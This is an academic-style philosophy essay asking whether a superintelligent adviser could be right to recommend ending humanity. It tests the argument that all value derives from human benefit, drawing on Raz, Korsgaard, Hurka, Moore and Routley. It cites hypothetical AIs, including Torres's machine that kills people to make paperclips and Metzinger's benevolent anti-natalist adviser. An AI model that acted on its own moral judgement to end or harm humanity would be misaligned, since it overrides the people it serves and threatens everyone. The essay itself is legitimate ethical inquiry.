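# Could It Be Morally Good to End Humanity if a Superintelligence Recommended It? The Argument from Human Benefit

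## The question, and the argument that all moral value comes back to human benefit

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Much of the writing about such machines is about whether people could control one and whether its goals would match theirs. Less has been written about its moral judgement. If it also surpasses people in ethics, it may reach moral conclusions that no person has reached, and some of them may be unwelcome. In the extreme case, a machine that people have good reason to call wiser than themselves about ethics advises that humanity should end. Humanity here means the species *Homo sapiens*. Some authors also use the word for any intelligent descendants that people may leave behind, including machines, and in that sense humanity might outlive the last human being.

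Torres (2014) argued in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* that humanity's destruction could be the best outcome if morality requires the greatest total happiness and a superintelligence could enjoy more of it than all human beings together. The machine in that essay gives no advice. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) described a machine that does give advice. It is benevolent, has accepted authority in ethics, and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. The literature has stayed small, and *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) reports that very few authors, if any, consider how superintelligent machines would regard humans.

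One natural reply is that the superintelligence must have made a mistake. According to this reply, whatever is morally good is good because it benefits human beings, and the death of all humans would benefit none of them. To judge this reply, we need some distinctions that people don't usually make in everyday talk.

### Terms and distinctions

Whether an outcome is good and whether an act is right are separate questions. Bramble explains in *Welfarism* that theories of value rank possible worlds, meaning complete histories of the universe. Theories of right action specify what people may do. For example, a judge who convicts an innocent man to stop a riot may minimize deaths and still act wrongly.

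Even if a superintelligence were correct that human extinction would be best, being correct would not give it the right to end humanity. Similarly, a doctor may be correct that an operation would be for the best and still have no right to operate on a patient who refuses.

Humanity could end in very different ways. Torres imagines a machine that takes people apart to make paperclips from their atoms. Bramble imagines a last generation that unanimously decides to have no children. Only the first scenario involves killing anyone. Metzinger has a peaceful ending in mind. Anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong, or a harm, to bring new people into existence, does not generally call for killing people who already exist.

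Something has final value if it is good for its own sake, as most people take happiness to be, and instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about, as money is good for what it buys. Philosophers often say "intrinsic" instead of "final", though they disagree a little about what "intrinsic" means. In *Value Theory* (2014), Thomas Hurka gives the example of someone who thinks pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it. A strict definition would not count that goodness as intrinsic, because it depends on how the pleasure is related to virtue, but a looser definition would. Hurka adopts the looser one and holds that the choice makes no substantive difference. The looser definition suits a discussion of benefit, since benefit is itself a relation between a thing and whoever gains from it.

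Benefit is wider than usefulness. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, points out that the arts can benefit a person instrumentally, by giving her something to talk about at a dinner party, and also non-instrumentally, by enriching her in their own right. So a philosopher can trace all value to benefit without claiming that everything valuable is merely useful.

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the phrase "good for". The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Welfare can also be negative. Someone who is in terrible agony and will remain so has a life that is worse for them than no life at all.

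Whether a being has welfare is a separate question from whether its welfare counts morally. A plant's life may go well or badly for the plant, yet few people think a gardener wrongs a rose by letting it wilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single account of welfare applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including non-human animals and perhaps artificial minds. That view concerns what welfare consists in and leaves open how much weight a dog's or a machine's welfare should have in a moral decision.

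### The argument

The reply to the adviser can now take a stricter form.

1. Whatever is good is so, in the end, because it benefits someone.
2. The beneficiaries that count, in the end, are human beings.
3. The end of humanity benefits no human being.
4. So the end of humanity cannot be morally good, and an adviser who says that it is has made an error or is not talking about morality.

This is the argument from human benefit. Statement (1) is the benefit premise, (2) the human premise and (3) the no-beneficiary premise.

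The words "in the end" allow the benefit to be indirect. A sewer is good because it keeps people from falling ill, even if nobody enjoys looking at it. Under the human premise, anything good must eventually benefit people in some way. Healthy bees, for example, would be good because people eat what the bees pollinate or like having bees around. Morality might also depend on human beings in other ways, such as through human opinion or agreement, but the argument relies only on benefit.

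The no-beneficiary premise rests on the thought that no human would be left to benefit once humanity has ended. The dead cannot enjoy anything, and the people who would have come later would never exist.

"Good" in the argument is comparative. Bramble suggests that whether it would be good for something to happen depends on whether the resulting world would be better, in any respect, than the world that would have come about otherwise. An adviser that recommends ending humanity must go further and think that the resulting world would be better on the whole than one in which humanity continued. It could think this even if it regarded extinction as only the lesser of two evils. Metzinger leaves open whether his machine would regard non-existence that way or as the best state of affairs.

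### Why people find it convincing

Theunissen traces the benefit premise to the Greeks. She says that Plato's Socrates held it to be a conceptual truth that the good benefits and the bad harms, and she takes the first sentence of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* to mean that everything people do, alone or together, is for the sake of living well. In her own version, a thing's value consists in what it contributes, or could contribute, to someone's good or to their life. She finds it difficult to understand how a thing could be good if it had no tendency to change anything for the better.

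The same pattern applies to the virtues, which might look like the hardest case for it. Theunissen borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that keeping promises is a virtue because people depend on one another and need a way to bind each other by word rather than by force. On this account, a moral demand that can feel like a bare "must" has a point that people can explain. Theunissen offers all this as a hypothesis to test on difficult cases, and she says that she has not fully defended it.

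Bramble finds welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the beings in it, attractive for similar reasons. Many people feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings, and welfarism explains this because such a universe would contain no welfare. Most things that seem plainly good, such as health, prosperity and the end of a conflict, seem good chiefly because they make lives go better. Bramble adds a challenge from Simon Keller, that anyone who believes in some further value ought to hesitate when that value requires making people worse off and is "of no good to anyone". Bramble asks readers to imagine that a scarce resource that could have helped them, or someone they love, is used for a purpose that benefits nobody. A defender of the argument sees the adviser's recommendation as the largest case of this kind, since everyone would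 lose.

These authors give less support to the human premise. Theunissen thinks that ethics pays special attention to the human good because "we are the beings whose subject ethics is". People do ethics, about their own conduct, in order to live well. But she does not claim that only human beings count. She is willing to accept that the good of any living thing gives people reasons to act, and she does not find it obvious that human welfare objectively matters more than the welfare of other animals. Her view therefore supports only the benefit premise, as do the considerations that Bramble lists, which concern sentient beings in general.

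*Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?* attributes to the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock a view that ties morality more closely to human beings. People treat moral principles with a special awe, let them direct their lives and demand that others follow them. Warnock thought these attitudes rest on the belief that the principle deeply affects human happiness. Without that belief, the attitudes may be signs of obsession, compulsion or taboo, and the principle need not be a moral one. If people held with perfect seriousness that no one must ever step on a certain stone, and the rule had no bearing on how anyone's life went, an anthropologist would probably call it a taboo. On Warnock's account, "humanity should end" risks the same classification if the superintelligence can't point to any gain for human beings, however solemnly it presents the principle.

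That is also why a morality that serves nobody can look like an arbitrary command. Some religious thinkers have answered a similar worry about divine law by saying that God's commands are based on human nature and human needs, so people can see the point of obeying them. If a machine's moral law had no such basis, the machine would be asking people to obey without giving them anything they could recognise as a reason.

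### What a critic has to deny

The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If the end of humanity were good, it would have to benefit someone (the benefit premise), and that someone would have to be human (the human premise). But it would benefit no human (the no-beneficiary premise). The premises therefore imply that the end of humanity would not be good.

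Writing the same reasoning in symbols makes one detail easier to see. Let G(x) mean "x is good", B(x, y) mean "x benefits y in the way that makes x good", H(y) mean "y is human", and e stand for the end of humanity.

1. For every x, if G(x), then there is some y such that B(x, y).
2. For every x and y, if B(x, y), then H(y).
3. There is no y such that both H(y) and B(e, y).
4. Therefore not G(e).

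The meaning of B matters here. A defender of the human premise can accept that a dog benefits from a bone, but denies that the dog's benefit by itself makes anything good.

The second half of the conclusion, about the adviser, follows whichever way the adviser uses "morally good". If it uses the words as other speakers do, its statement is false. If it uses them in some other sense, its statement may be true but is not about morality. Similarly, someone who insists that a bishop in chess moves straight ahead is either wrong about chess or playing a different game. The machine's intelligence makes no difference to the argument, because if the premises are true, they are true no matter who disagrees with them.

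A critic who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject at least one premise. Denying the benefit premise means holding that some things, perhaps a great painting or a world in which the wicked do not prosper, make an outcome better without being better for anyone. Denying the human premise means holding that benefits to other beings can make an outcome good in their own right, as Torres does in weighing a machine's happiness against that of people. Denying the no-beneficiary premise means holding that the end of humanity would be better for at least some human beings, actual or possible, which is the position of Metzinger's machine.

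Even a sound version of the argument would show only what is good, not which acts are right. Consequentialism connects the two by holding that an act is required, permissible or wrong depending on what it, or acts relevantly like it, contributes to the value of the world. A consequentialist who accepted the conclusion would have no moral reason to end humanity, since only a better outcome could provide one. People who reject consequentialism need another way to connect goodness and rightness. A rule against killing people without their consent would condemn the paperclip machine, but it would do so whether or not the outcome was good, so the argument from human benefit would add little. The rule does not apply to Bramble's last generation, who kill nobody and get what they want. If the argument is sound, their choice to have no children does not make the world better, but showing that it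 is wrong requires a further premise about what people owe to one another, or to those who might have lived.

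## Whether everything good must be good for someone

Philosophers have defended several claims similar to the benefit premise, and an argument for one is easy to mistake for an argument for the others. The claims differ in what they would allow the adviser to recommend, so assessing the case for the premise requires distinguishing them first.

### Welfarism, the person-affecting view and the denial of simple goodness

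The economist Amartya Sen gave welfarism its standard definition in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979): a state of affairs ranks higher when the individuals in it have more welfare, or "utility", and nothing else affects its rank. A welfarist must rank two outcomes equally if the same people fare equally well in both, even if one came about through fraud.

On the person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Jan Narveson, an early defender, thought that people have reason to make others happy but no reason to create extra happy people. Larry Temkin, a critic, called the view "the Slogan". Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, distinguishes two readings of it that go back to Derek Parfit. On the wide reading, anything good must be a state of some person, or make some individual's life good. On the narrow reading,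 it must make some person's life better than that life would otherwise have been. The two readings differ over choices that affect which people will exist.

Hurka calls a thing "simply good" if it is good, period, as opposed to good for someone or good as a member of some kind, the way a sharp knife is a good knife. Peter Geach, Philippa Foot, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Richard Kraut have denied, for different reasons, that simple goodness has any use in ethics.

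Someone can hold any of these views without the others. For example, a utilitarian who adds up happiness and thinks the world improves whenever a couple has a happy child is a welfarist, because only welfare affects how she ranks outcomes. But she rejects the narrow person-affecting view, because she thinks the world would be worse if the couple stayed childless, even though there would then be no child for whom it was worse. She may also believe in simple goodness. Hurka cites L. W. Sumner and Roger Crisp, who hold that well-being is the only thing that is simply good.

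Suppose that a dose of medicine can go either to an honest woman or to the thief who stole it from her, and that it would help each of them equally. Each outcome is worse for one of them, so the person-affecting view does not settle which is better. Someone who prefers the woman's recovery because she deserves it can accept that view but is no longer a welfarist, because he is ranking the outcomes by past conduct and not only by welfare. He can also call her recovery simply good. As Hurka points out, neither reading of the person-affecting view needs a basic notion of value other than simple goodness.

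A philosopher can also deny simple goodness without accepting the other views. If she thinks that "good outcome" makes no sense by itself, she has no ranking of outcomes for welfare to determine. Another philosopher may think that all goodness is goodness for someone, and that a happy life is good for the child who gets it even though nobody would have been worse off without it. She need not accept the narrow person-affecting view.

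"Good" in the argument from human benefit is comparative, so the benefit premise comes closest to the narrow person-affecting view, on which the end of humanity makes things better only if someone gains by it. Welfarism does not imply this view. Suppose that everyone now alive will have an equally good life with or without children, and that if they have them, a billion descendants will lead lives slightly worse than no life at all. A welfarist who adds up welfare will conclude that childlessness gives the better outcome. Yet nobody now alive gains from it, and whether the descendants gain by never existing is a separate dispute. So someone who finds welfarism attractive for the reasons Bramble lists still lacks the premise needed to reject the adviser's recommendation.

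### Raz, Korsgaard and Theunissen

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, gave a well-known version of the premise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his "humanistic principle", the goodness or badness of anything ultimately comes from what it contributes, or could contribute, to human life and its quality. The restriction to human life is separate from the idea of contribution. Theunissen uses almost the same wording in her own account, but with "someone" in place of human beings.

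The words "or could contribute" allow something to be good even if it never benefits anyone. A cave painting that nobody has found contributes nothing to anyone's life, and neither does a vaccine that stays in a freezer until it expires. If only actual contributions counted, the painting would become good on the day someone discovered it, and the vaccine would never be good. If possible contributions count too, both are good all along because of what they could do for people.

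If a thing can be good merely because it could benefit someone, then the no-beneficiary premise in the argument from human benefit must be that the end of humanity could not benefit any human being in any circumstances. That is much harder to defend than the claim that it would benefit nobody, since death can be better than unending agony and we can imagine a future in which everyone alive faces such agony. The argument is no longer valid if the first premise is about possible benefit and the third is about actual benefit. It is probably best to use actual benefit for events, such as the end of humanity, and possible benefit for things such as paintings and vaccines.

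Raz also held that values depend on people in a different way. In *The Practice of Value* (2001), he argues that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices that sustain them. The excellences of Greek tragedy did not exist before people wrote, staged and watched tragedies. They still exist, although those practices disappeared long ago. Raz's claim is about how values come into being, not whom they benefit. It would not support the argument against the adviser, because he allows that a value can outlast the practice that created it.

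Christine Korsgaard's version, in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), is wider than Raz's humanistic principle. She thinks that whatever is good must be good for some creature, human or animal, and calls such goodness "tethered". It is therefore always fair to ask for whom an outcome is better. Korsgaard also concludes that we cannot simply add up the goods of different creatures, because there is no one for whom the total is good. Many utilitarians would resist this conclusion, but if she is right, it is a problem for a superintelligence whose case for extinction rests on such a total.

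People are a hard case for all such views. If things are good because they benefit people, it seems that people must already matter, and not only because they benefit something else. Kant thought so, and *The Value of Humanity*, Theunissen's doctoral dissertation, reports that he compared absolute value to a jewel that shines by itself and has its full worth in itself. Later philosophers who draw on Kant, including David Velleman and Raz himself, have argued for this. Spreading lies about an election may help the white nationalist cause, but that doesn't make it valuable, because the cause has no value. In the same way, they say, what is good for people can matter only if people matter. If people mattered only because they were good for something else, the same question would arise about that thing, and so on without end.

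Theunissen once accepted part of this argument and now rejects it. She agrees that a means takes its value from its end. But when a book enriches a reader, she thinks the enrichment fully explains the book's value, without anyone first having to establish the reader's worth. In her view, people do have value, of the ordinary relational sort. They can have ends, such as raising a family or studying philosophy, that give shape to what they do. By pursuing such ends well they live well, which is good for them. People are therefore valuable because they can be good for themselves.

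If this argument works, the benefit premise passes a hard test, and there is also a reason against carrying out the adviser's plan by killing people. Theunissen infers that everyone has reason not to destroy people's capacity to have ends, which killing them does. But this reason seems to concern people who already have that capacity. A generation that chose to have no children would leave everyone's capacity intact, and it is less clear that the argument gives anyone a reason to create more people who have it.

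### Explaining a good by saying whom it serves

The main support for the premise comes from how people justify calling things good. When asked why a nourishing meal is good, they point to its benefit to the eater. They justify Theunissen's other examples, a talk with a friend and a vocation that gives structure to a life, in the same way. Foot explained why kindness and compassion are virtues by the fact that every human being needs help in facing loss. Because this kind of explanation fits such different things, benefit seems to be what they have in common.

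How far the examples support the benefit premise depends partly on how much one expects of a theory. *Value Theory* accepts that a theory is more appealing when it unifies its values, but not if it must set aside values that seem compelling in their own right. The examples show that benefit explains many goods, but the premise requires it to explain all of them, which a list of favourable cases cannot establish.

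Hurka makes a more fundamental objection. Suppose, for simplicity, that pleasure is the only thing worth promoting. A philosopher who relies on "good for" might reason like this:

1. People ought to promote what is simply good.
2. Only what is good for individuals is simply good.
3. Only pleasure is good for individuals.
4. So people ought to promote only pleasure.

A philosopher who does without "good for" can get there faster:

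1. People ought to promote what is simply good.
2. Only pleasure is simply good.
3. So people ought to promote only pleasure.

Hurka asks what "good for someone" adds to "good". Defenders usually answer that "good for" involves a relation to someone, which he thinks could mean either of two things. The first is that a thing is good for you because of some relation it has to you, for instance that you enjoy it or that it suits your nature. But simple goodness can also depend on relations. Many philosophers count knowledge as simply good, and knowledge is a match between a belief and the world. The second possible meaning is that the value itself, and not only its basis, is somehow "for you". Hurka finds this obscure and complains that nobody has explained it.

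If he is right, facts about justification cannot settle the question. "The hospital is good because it relieves people's pain" fits both the benefit premise and the view that relief from pain is simply good wherever it occurs. A believer in simple goodness can also agree that nothing is good unless it is part of some individual's life. Hastings Rashdall, a contemporary of Moore, held that every good is the good of some individual, and so denied that equal distribution is itself good. His view is the wide person-affecting view without any special notion of benefit.

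Theunissen chooses the interpretation that Hurka finds obscure. She thinks the value itself is relational because it consists in a positive change in someone, such as being nourished or consoled. Beyond that, she is inclined to treat "good for" as a basic notion that nobody can define in other terms. It is reasonable to treat some notion as basic, since explanation has to stop somewhere, and Moore treated "good" this way. So the disagreement is partly about which basic notion to start with.

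Other philosophers reverse the order of explanation and use goodness to explain benefit. Regan (2004), in *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, agrees that people should care about what happens in one another's lives. But he doubts that this obligation is best explained by a duty to promote others' well-being, a duty he says many would regard as the first axiom of moral theory. Regan finds that much of what goes on in his own life has intrinsic value, good and bad, but he can find no deep personal "worth" on which this value depends. Lovett and Riedener (2024), in *The good life as the life in touch with the good*, give a similar theory, on which some things are simply good or bad, and the life that is good for you is one in contact with the good. On a view like this, a great novel enriches its reader because the novel is good.

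The view that things benefit us because they are already good is fairly convincing for great novels but strained for food. A meal nourishes a hungry child through its calories and protein, and would do so whether or not anyone thought food had value of its own. The view may be right about some goods, while others are good because they benefit us. The benefit premise would then be true of food and medicine but false, or at least unproven, for art and knowledge.

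A benefit may also be bad, as in *Value Theory*'s example of a torturer who enjoys his victim's pain. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, has to say that enjoying the pain is better than being indifferent to it. The benefit premise doesn't imply this, because it holds that everything good benefits someone and leaves open whether every benefit is good. But if some benefits are good and others aren't, something besides benefit must explain the difference.

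Theunissen responds that sadistic enjoyment is not a benefit at all. She thinks people live well partly by caring about others in the right way. She describes a friend who gets in touch only when he needs something and asks about one's health only as a formality. Anyone who cares about him wishes, for his sake, that he took a real interest, because he is missing what makes friendship worth having. She acknowledges that this is an ambitious view of the human good and that one example doesn't prove it.

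Theunissen's view also complicates the case against the adviser. If acting well is part of what benefits a person, nobody can tell who benefits from a decision without first knowing whether it is a good one. Suppose a last generation forgoes children out of compassion, and the adviser is right that compassion calls for this. On Theunissen's view, they might be better off for having acted well, and the no-beneficiary premise would be in doubt. To deny that they benefit, a defender of the premise would have to show that the choice is mistaken, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

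### Why anyone should care about a good that reaches nobody

Even if some things could be good without being good for anyone, a defender of the premise can ask why people should pay attention to them. Simon Keller raised this kind of challenge, which Bramble takes up. Hurka reports Peter Railton's proposal that anything good for a person must connect with what that person would find compelling or attractive to some degree. It would be odd to insist that something was good for a man who could never find it at all appealing. Similarly, something that could fail to appeal to anyone might not seem good.

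But people can care about something without gaining by it. *Value Theory* mentions a person who hopes that there is life on Mars. If there is, and she never finds out, it is hard to see how her own life has gone better. If the Martian life is microbial, probably nobody else's life has gone better either. Still, she was not confused to hope for it. People also want species to survive in places they will never visit, and want the truth about an ancient crime to come out long after everyone involved has died. Such wishes may be misguided, but they are common enough to show that people can be moved by something other than benefit. The motivational argument would need a further reason to think that people ought not to be moved in this way.

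The benefit premise faces a version of the same difficulty. If something is good for Anna, that explains why Anna should want it, but not why Ben should. If all facts about value were about what is good for particular people, each of us might have reason to look after only ourselves. Theunissen credits Regan with pressing this objection and regards it as a basic challenge to her account.

Theunissen's answer draws on Thomas Nagel, who argued that everyone has reason to want other people, whoever they are, to be free of pain and to have food and shelter. He thought that other goods, such as climbing Mount Kilimanjaro, matter only to the person who has adopted them as goals. Theunissen disagrees with him about these other goods. Someone with no interest in mountains can still recognise skill, self-reliance and trust between climbers as parts of a good human life, and so has some reason to help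 a climber.

This closes the gap between Anna's good and Ben's reasons, but it may bring simple goodness back in. If everyone has reason to want Anna's relief from pain, a follower of Moore will say that her relief is simply good. Hurka argues similarly that when one act would help Anna and another would help Ben, the right act depends on which outcome is better, and "better" here cannot mean better for Anna or better for Ben. Theunissen rejects the assumption that the right act is the one with the better outcome. She says a woman may put her sister first without mistakenly thinking that her sister's flourishing matters more than a stranger's.

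Korsgaard's reply works well for sisters but helps less with the adviser, whose recommendation is about which world is better on the whole. It seems she could reject the recommendation as ill-formed by refusing to talk about what is "better on the whole." But then she could not say that extinction would make the world worse, only that it would be terrible for particular people and that they have every reason to prevent it.

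Raz (2004), in *The role of well-being*, finds it misleading to suggest that people who care about someone care about that person's well-being. He concludes that well-being has a much more modest role in personal and ethical life. A philosopher can therefore trace the goodness of things to human life, as Raz did earlier in the humanistic principle, without supposing that concern for benefit motivates everything people rightly do for one another.

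### Whether "good" makes sense by itself

The linguistic argument is potentially the most powerful, because if "simply good" were meaningless there would be no need to look for examples of it. Geach began it in 1956 with an observation about adjectives. Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyesight can see that it is a car. Together, you know that it is a red car. You could not learn that it is a *good* car by one of you finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car, because you must know what kind of thing it is before you can judge whether it is good. Geach concluded that "good" always needs a noun to complete it, as "big" does in "big flea".

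Foot applied a similar suspicion to ethics. She argued that utilitarians wrongly assume the phrase "the best state of affairs" has a clear meaning. Thomson held that whatever is good is good in some particular way, such as good for use in making cheesecake, good as Hamlet or good with children.

Hurka replies that people use "good" without a noun all the time, as when they say "It's good that…" about some event. He lists other critics who have rejected Geach's claim, including Kraut, whose own objection to simple goodness, in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), doesn't rest on grammar. Kraut compares simple goodness to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The word "phlogiston" was meaningful, but there was no such substance, and chemistry got on better without it. Kraut thinks that ethics, likewise, needs only "good for".

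One of his reasons, as Hurka presents it, is that value ought to vary from one subject to another. For example, reading fiction is good for an adult but does nothing for an infant. But Hurka argues that simple goodness can depend on relations. If so, someone who believes in simple goodness can agree, and say that it is simply good when a reader who can appreciate a novel does so, but that reading it to a baby produces no such good.

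Even if Geach and Thomson were right about language, the benefit premise would not follow. A good poison is good of its kind, but it benefits nobody who drinks it. Thomson did think that "good for" is ultimately the more basic notion, but according to Theunissen, she later declined to identify being good with being good *for*, because everything is good for something or other. Piller (2014) also observes that sentences about what is good for someone do not fit well with the claim that "good" always goes with a noun. "Exercise is good for her", for instance, does not class exercise as a good thing of some kind. Piller's own position is more favourable to the premise, since he thinks that being good for us explains many cases of being good of a kind. Good weather, for example, is weather that is good for people, although a farmer whose crops need rain would not ordinarily call dark clouds a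 sign of a nice day.

Hurka has long made the linguistic argument against "good for" instead. *'Good' and 'Good for'* (Hurka 1987) defined "good" as what everyone ought morally to desire and pursue, and called "good for" the curse of moral philosophy because it has four meanings. Hurka now considers that paper inadequate, but he still thinks ordinary speech gives little support to the philosophers' notion of benefit. Regular oil changes are good for a car, which has no welfare. "The tax cut was good for the rich" may mean only that it left them with more money. If someone says that pleasure is good for you, most listeners will suppose that it improves your health, perhaps by lowering your blood pressure, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the phrase only in terms of health and usefulness.

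This shows that philosophers use "good for" in a specialised sense. But they use many words in specialised senses, and Hurka concedes that ethics might still need the notion. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, argues that it does. He thinks that well-being consists of several separate things, including pleasure, friendship and significant achievement, but he denies that listing them makes the general concept unimportant. *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness* (Rowland 2016) suggests that we need not choose between simple goodness and goodness for someone. It analyses both, along with goodness of a kind, in terms of reasons for certain people to have favourable attitudes. If that analysis succeeds, all three notions are legitimate and none is the source of the others.

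### How much of the benefit premise survives

None of these arguments makes the benefit premise true by definition. An adviser who said that the end of humanity would be good, though it would benefit nobody, would not be misusing the word "good". Even Kraut, perhaps the most determined opponent of simple goodness, would agree that the sentence is grammatical. The linguistic argument therefore doesn't support the defender's fallback claim that such a machine must be talking about something other than morality. That claim would have to rest on some other connection between morality and human beings, such as the one Warnock proposed.

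The explanatory argument is stronger. It makes it reasonable to ask whom any supposed good benefits, and to be suspicious when there is no answer. This puts a heavy burden on an adviser whose recommendation would end everyone's life. But the adviser can still meet that burden, and Theunissen herself offers the premise as a hypothesis. Regan's position is no more secure, since he admits in *How to Be a Moorean* (2003) that philosophers now ridicule Moore's most characteristic doctrines more often than they defend them.

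The wide version of the premise, that anything good or bad is good or bad as part of someone's life, holds up well. Even Hurka's arguments do not refute it, because a believer in simple goodness can accept it, as Rashdall did. But it does not rule out what the adviser recommends. If a billion miserable lives would be bad, a world without them can be better because they are absent, and this is consistent with the wide version because the badness would have been part of those lives. To block this, the defender has to insist that some particular person must end up better off. That is the narrow version, and the three arguments give it much less support. The fact that people explain goods by pointing to lives that go well does not show that nothing can be an improvement unless the same person would otherwise have fared worse.

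## Value that is not anyone's benefit

To refute the benefit premise, a critic needs two outcomes, one better than the other, where nobody fares better in the better one. Philosophers have proposed several such pairs, and they call the value that makes the difference "impersonal". The word has two meanings. It can mean goods that are nobody's welfare, such as the beauty of a canyon or the survival of a beetle species. Anyone who accepts such goods has to give up welfarism. It can also mean ordinary welfare, counted without asking whether anyone is better off than they would otherwise have been. A strict welfarist can accept impersonal value in this second sense and give up only the narrow person-affecting view.

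### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that nothing is good unless it is related to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. He said no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that nobody could ever contemplate. G. E. Moore answered him in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. They were to suppose that no human being had ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that people who could bring it about would have a duty to do so if they could achieve nothing better.

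He granted that such a choice would probably never arise, that spectators would make the beautiful world even better, and that in any real choice some effect on conscious beings would matter more than beauty alone. But if beauty counts for anything when nothing else is at stake, Sidgwick's principle is false.

Sidgwick asked people to consider calmly whether they could justify caring about beauty or knowledge except by what it does for the happiness of sentient beings. He also observed that common sense praises such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce, so his case did not depend on one imagined choice. A welfarist can add that nobody can compare Moore's worlds fairly, because a reader has to picture them, and anyone who pictures a heap of filth is already disgusted. Moore's description of the ugly world itself relies on human reactions, since he filled it with whatever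 is most disgusting "to us".

This reply is quite damaging, and Moore himself lost confidence in his answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he said later in the same book that beauty on its own has little value at most and may have none. By 1942 he held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience (quoted in Lamb 2018, *The Last Man*). His change of mind doesn't prove his first answer wrong, but the only support for the two-worlds example was an intuition, and that intuition is weak if Moore himself could not keep it.

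Moore did not become a welfarist, however. His principle of organic unities says that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts would have alone. Suppose a woman's admiring experience of a mountain is worth 10 and the mountain's beauty by itself is worth nothing. If the mountain is real and causes her experience, Moore would add something for the combination, say 5, for a total of 15. A hallucination that felt exactly the same would be worth only 10. A welfarist who is not a hedonist can easily reply that contact with something real makes the woman's own life go better, so the extra 5 is part of her welfare.

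The same principle weakens Bramble's appeal, in support of welfarism, to the feeling that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings. Even if the feeling is correct, it doesn't follow that only welfare matters. Knowledge and love also need minds, so a universe without minds would lack them too. The feeling is therefore consistent with a theory on which knowledge and love have value beyond their benefit to anyone.

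### The last man on Earth

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described the last man to survive the collapse of the world, who destroys every living thing he can before he dies. We can suppose the killing is painless. Routley was attacking a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man harms no other human being, so if he acts wrongly, the principle is false.

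As Lamb points out, this argument is about which acts are permissible, and Routley's first version does not require living things to have value of their own. Someone might condemn the last man only for his motives, since he seems to be destroying things for no good reason. Routley's second example is meant to rule out that reply. Radiation has left a large population unable to have children, and they know they are the last people. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations, all for ordinary reasons such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping everyone too busy to brood about the end. Routley thought they too behave badly.

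*Value Theory* gives a version that directly concerns outcomes. The last human being can either set off a bomb that destroys all life forever or refrain and let the plants and animals live on. If all value were in human minds, there would be no reason to prefer either choice.

A welfarist can agree that the bomb makes things worse, because the animals would lose lives that were going well for them. This welfarist rejects the human premise but keeps the benefit premise. A test of the benefit premise has to leave out the animals, and even then someone may say that a tree benefits from staying alive. Suppose the last man will fell two hundred trees, and can choose either trees of a common species or the last two hundred of a rare one. Each felled tree loses as much either way. If felling the rare trees is worse, that is because it destroys the species, not because any individual tree loses more.

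People disagree about cases as bare as this. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, proposed a similar case in which every person is certain to die next Christmas Day. He thought anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Don Mannison, another early critic, asked what could be said to someone who lacks intuitions of this kind. He wanted to know which answer is correct, and a survey would show only which answer people tend to give. He thought a world without valuers would contain no values.

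Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object to philosophers who define "moral" or "value" so that only human beings count. Ordinary usage does not require this restriction, so anyone who writes it into a definition has assumed what is in dispute.

Routley also considered revising the principle he was attacking to forbid acts that would harm other people if they were there. This revision resembles Raz's appeal to possible benefit, and a defender of the benefit premise could use it to call the forest good. But the argument from human benefit has to judge events by their actual benefits, and by that standard felling a forest that nobody will ever visit makes nothing worse. The defender has to accept this conclusion. It isn't contradictory, but many people will find it harder to accept than the claim that Moore's two worlds are equally worthless.

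### Equality and desert

Some proposed impersonal goods concern how welfare is distributed. Suppose that half of a population has welfare of 100 and the other half 50, and that a disaster brings everyone down to 50. Nobody has gained, but anyone who values equality for its own sake must say that the outcome is better in one respect, though they can add that the lost welfare matters far more. The levelling-down objection is that even this limited claim is absurd. Temkin thinks that much of the objection's force comes from the person-affecting view, which he calls the Slogan, and that the Slogan would also rule out ideals that people are less willing to give up. *Egalitarianism Defended* goes further and questions the wide person-affecting principle and the restriction of value to welfare.

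His clearest example is desert. It seems bad for sinners to fare better than saints, even if this isn't worse for either of them in any respect. Suppose a murderer who was never caught has welfare of 80, while a devoted nurse has 60. In a second outcome, the nurse still has 60 but the murderer has 50. The second outcome is worse for the murderer and better for nobody, yet many people think it is better in at least one way.

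Moore's principle of organic unities shows how this could be so. Suppose the murderer's vice counts as −10 and his suffering as −5. Moore held that the combination of vice and suffering also has a positive value of its own. If that value is 8, the total is −7, which is better than the −10 of vice without punishment, even though the pain itself is still bad. *Value Theory* finds this plausible because the right response to a deserved punishment is sombre, and plain pleasure at it would seem wrong.

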